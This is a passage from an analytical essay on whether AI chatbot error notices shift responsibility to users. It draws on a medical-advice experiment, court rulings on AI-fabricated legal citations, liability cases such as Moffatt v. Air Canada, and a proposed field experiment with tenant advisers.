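| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

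In every group that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of participants named a relevant condition in their final answer, and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group was significantly more likely to name a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds, and did about as well at choosing the level of care.

Part of the loss occurred because people left out information the model needed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message was incomplete, and the person supplied more information later in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

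The rest of the loss came after the model answered. A relevant condition came up in about two thirds of the conversations but in only about a third of final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. Many of them didn't follow the model when it was right, so a notice that only lowered their trust could have made their answers worse.

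The experiment was limited because participants earned £2.25 and felt no pain or fear, and because the researchers collected the data in 2024 with models that are now old. Newer products may do better, but *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that a health assistant OpenAI launched in January 2026 recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. That study had no human users. Bean and colleagues also repeated their experiment with GPT-4o simulating the participants. The simulated participants did better than the real ones, and their scores barely predicted how people did on each case, so a company can't replace testing on people with this kind of simulation.

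### What court filings can and cannot show

Lawyers have much stronger reasons to check an AI assistant's answers than people in experiments do. A lawyer who files a false citation can lose money, a client and their reputation, and looking up a case in a legal database usually takes little time. If people failed to check only because the stakes were low and checking took too much effort, lawyers would seldom file invented cases.

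Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database of court rulings involving AI fabrications, kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The total was 1,434 on 14 May. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave it as 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the cases from that year. The database has therefore grown by about five cases a day throughout 2026, much faster than in 2025, but the rate has not risen during the year.

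Charlotin's database includes cases in which a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that someone relied on material invented by AI. Most involve citations to cases that don't exist, but some involve false quotations or misdescriptions of real cases. He also includes some rulings in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough for inclusion, and he doesn't try to track all uses of AI in court.

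Many of the people in the database aren't lawyers. In a copy of the database from early May 2026, 28 of the 50 latest rulings concerned people representing themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. The other four involved judges, a prosecutor, an arbitrator and an unspecified party. People without lawyers also have a lot to lose, but they may not know how to look up a case.

The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain fabrications, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and courts find fabrications in 500. The next year, lawyers file 400,000 and courts find fabrications in 1,000. The count has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 0.5% to 0.25%. Judges and opponents may also have become better at spotting invented cases, which would raise the count even if lawyers were no more careless.

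Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping in 2023 that publicity about the first famous case would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the mistake, and calls that assumption naive. The database shows that some lawyers still made the mistake, but it doesn't record those who avoided it because of the publicity, so the count of cases can't show how well the publicity worked as a warning.

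The cases show that lawyers do not always check an AI assistant's answers, even when the stakes are high and checking is quick. Some may have believed they had no need to check. In three of the 18 lawyers' cases, the database lists a legal research product, LexisNexis or CoCounsel, as the tool. Lawyers might expect such products to cite only real cases, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found fabrications in 17% to 33% of the answers from leading legal research tools.

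### Whether a warning moves responsibility to the user

There is a reasonable case for holding users responsible once a company has warned them. A user knows how she will use an answer and how much harm an error would do, and the company usually doesn't. She can check the claims that matter and ignore the rest. If companies had to pay for every false answer, they might stop answering medical and legal questions, including many they would have answered correctly.

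The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" doesn't identify any particular mistake. The company behind a chatbot knows much more than users about where its model fails, and it may also have encouraged them to rely on the product. Blanchard and colleagues describe how the US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay for claiming, without evidence, that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. The final order, in January 2025, included a $193,000 penalty.

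The best-known ruling against a company is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot after his grandmother died. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the chatbot falsely told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A British Columbia tribunal called this argument "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable.

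The dispute was about whether an airline is responsible for what its chatbot says, so it is weaker evidence of how a court would treat a clear warning. It also concerned a statement about the airline's own fares, which customers can reasonably expect it to know, whereas nobody expects OpenAI to know every country's rent law.

Courts have been firm with lawyers since *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023, when a federal court in New York sanctioned attorneys for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a Canadian court ordered a lawyer to pay costs and audit all her files.

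Among the 2026 rulings in the May copy of Charlotin's database, nine of the 18 cases involving lawyers list a monetary penalty, from $1,000 to $17,200. The Supreme Court of Alabama imposed the largest and also referred the lawyer to the bar. None of the 28 people representing themselves has a penalty listed, and courts most often just warned them. Courts evidently expect more of lawyers because their job includes checking what they file.

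Some fabrications got past the people responsible for catching them. In *Payne v. The State*, decided in May 2026, the database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. Georgia's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order and imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it. In April, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. The parties in such cases may never have seen the assistant or its warning, much like the Maccabi supporters in Birmingham.

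In all these cases, responsibility fell on whoever presented the false statement to someone else, whether the airline to its customer or the lawyer to the court, and a notice on ChatGPT doesn't change that. But none of these rulings decides what the maker of a general-purpose assistant owes a user who read its notice and relied on a false answer anyway.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't help answer that question either, because its duties to disclose AI systems and make AI-generated content identifiable don't concern accuracy. A company could meet both duties while its assistant regularly gives false answers, and the article doesn't require it to publish error rates or mark doubtful passages.

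Telling people that a chatbot is AI may add little to what they already know. In the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of people who saw no label still knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. Telling participants that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its influence. This supports the idea that a disclosure works better when it tells people something they don't know, although a warning about persuasion differs from one about false facts.

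### A field experiment that could settle the question

Large collections of records from real users already exist. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, for instance, analyzes 116,890 sessions in which people consulted an online symptom checker. But those users chose whether to use a questionnaire or a chatbot, so differences between the two groups may reflect the kinds of people who chose each one. The site also recorded what care people said they would seek, but not whether they sought it. A decisive study would need to assign users at random and record their final decisions.

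A large advice charity for tenants could run a field experiment with advisers who use an assistant to prepare letters about rent and repairs. It could randomly assign each adviser to see no notice, the usual notice, a specific warning beside answers that are more likely to be wrong, or the relevant passage of law next to each answer. The experiment should run for at least six months, so that advisers have time to get used to the notice.

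Housing lawyers who don't know which group an adviser is in would review a random sample of answers and the letters based on them. They would review each letter after the adviser approved it but before it was sent, so that no tenant acted on an error. The main results would be how often advisers used the assistant's true statements and how often they used its false ones, which would be the model's own errors, occurring at their natural rate.

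The charity should also record what happens before a letter is finished. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring skepticism, attempted verification, successful verification and reliance separately. Advisers could flag answers they doubt, and software could log which sources they open. The charity should not rely on advisers' memory of the notice, because in the experiment on transparency, 29.5% of the people who had seen no AI label reported seeing one.

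The same study could test whether people need to encounter fabrications to learn to spot them. When reviewers find false statements in letters, the charity could tell a random half of the advisers about their own errors at once, and correct the others' letters without comment until the study ends. If the advisers who were told then use fewer false statements than the others for months, and nearly as many true ones, the experience has made them better at telling the two apart.

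The study would have to be large. If 4% of answers are false and advisers use 60% of those, detecting a fall to 50% would take about 385 false answers per group, which means about 9,600 answers per group, or 38,500 across the four groups. Because each adviser contributes many answers and has settled habits, the study might need twice as many. To rule out a small drop in the use of true answers, the researchers would need many more advisers, or a few months of records from before the notices change so they could compare each adviser's work before and after.

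Advisers who know that a lawyer might read their letters could become more careful, or less careful because they expect the lawyer to catch mistakes. They are also paid to get the law right, so the results might not apply to a tenant using an assistant on her own. The company that makes an assistant could easily vary the warning for millions of such users, but its records usually end with the conversation, so it would have to ask the tenant whether she went on to pay the higher rent.
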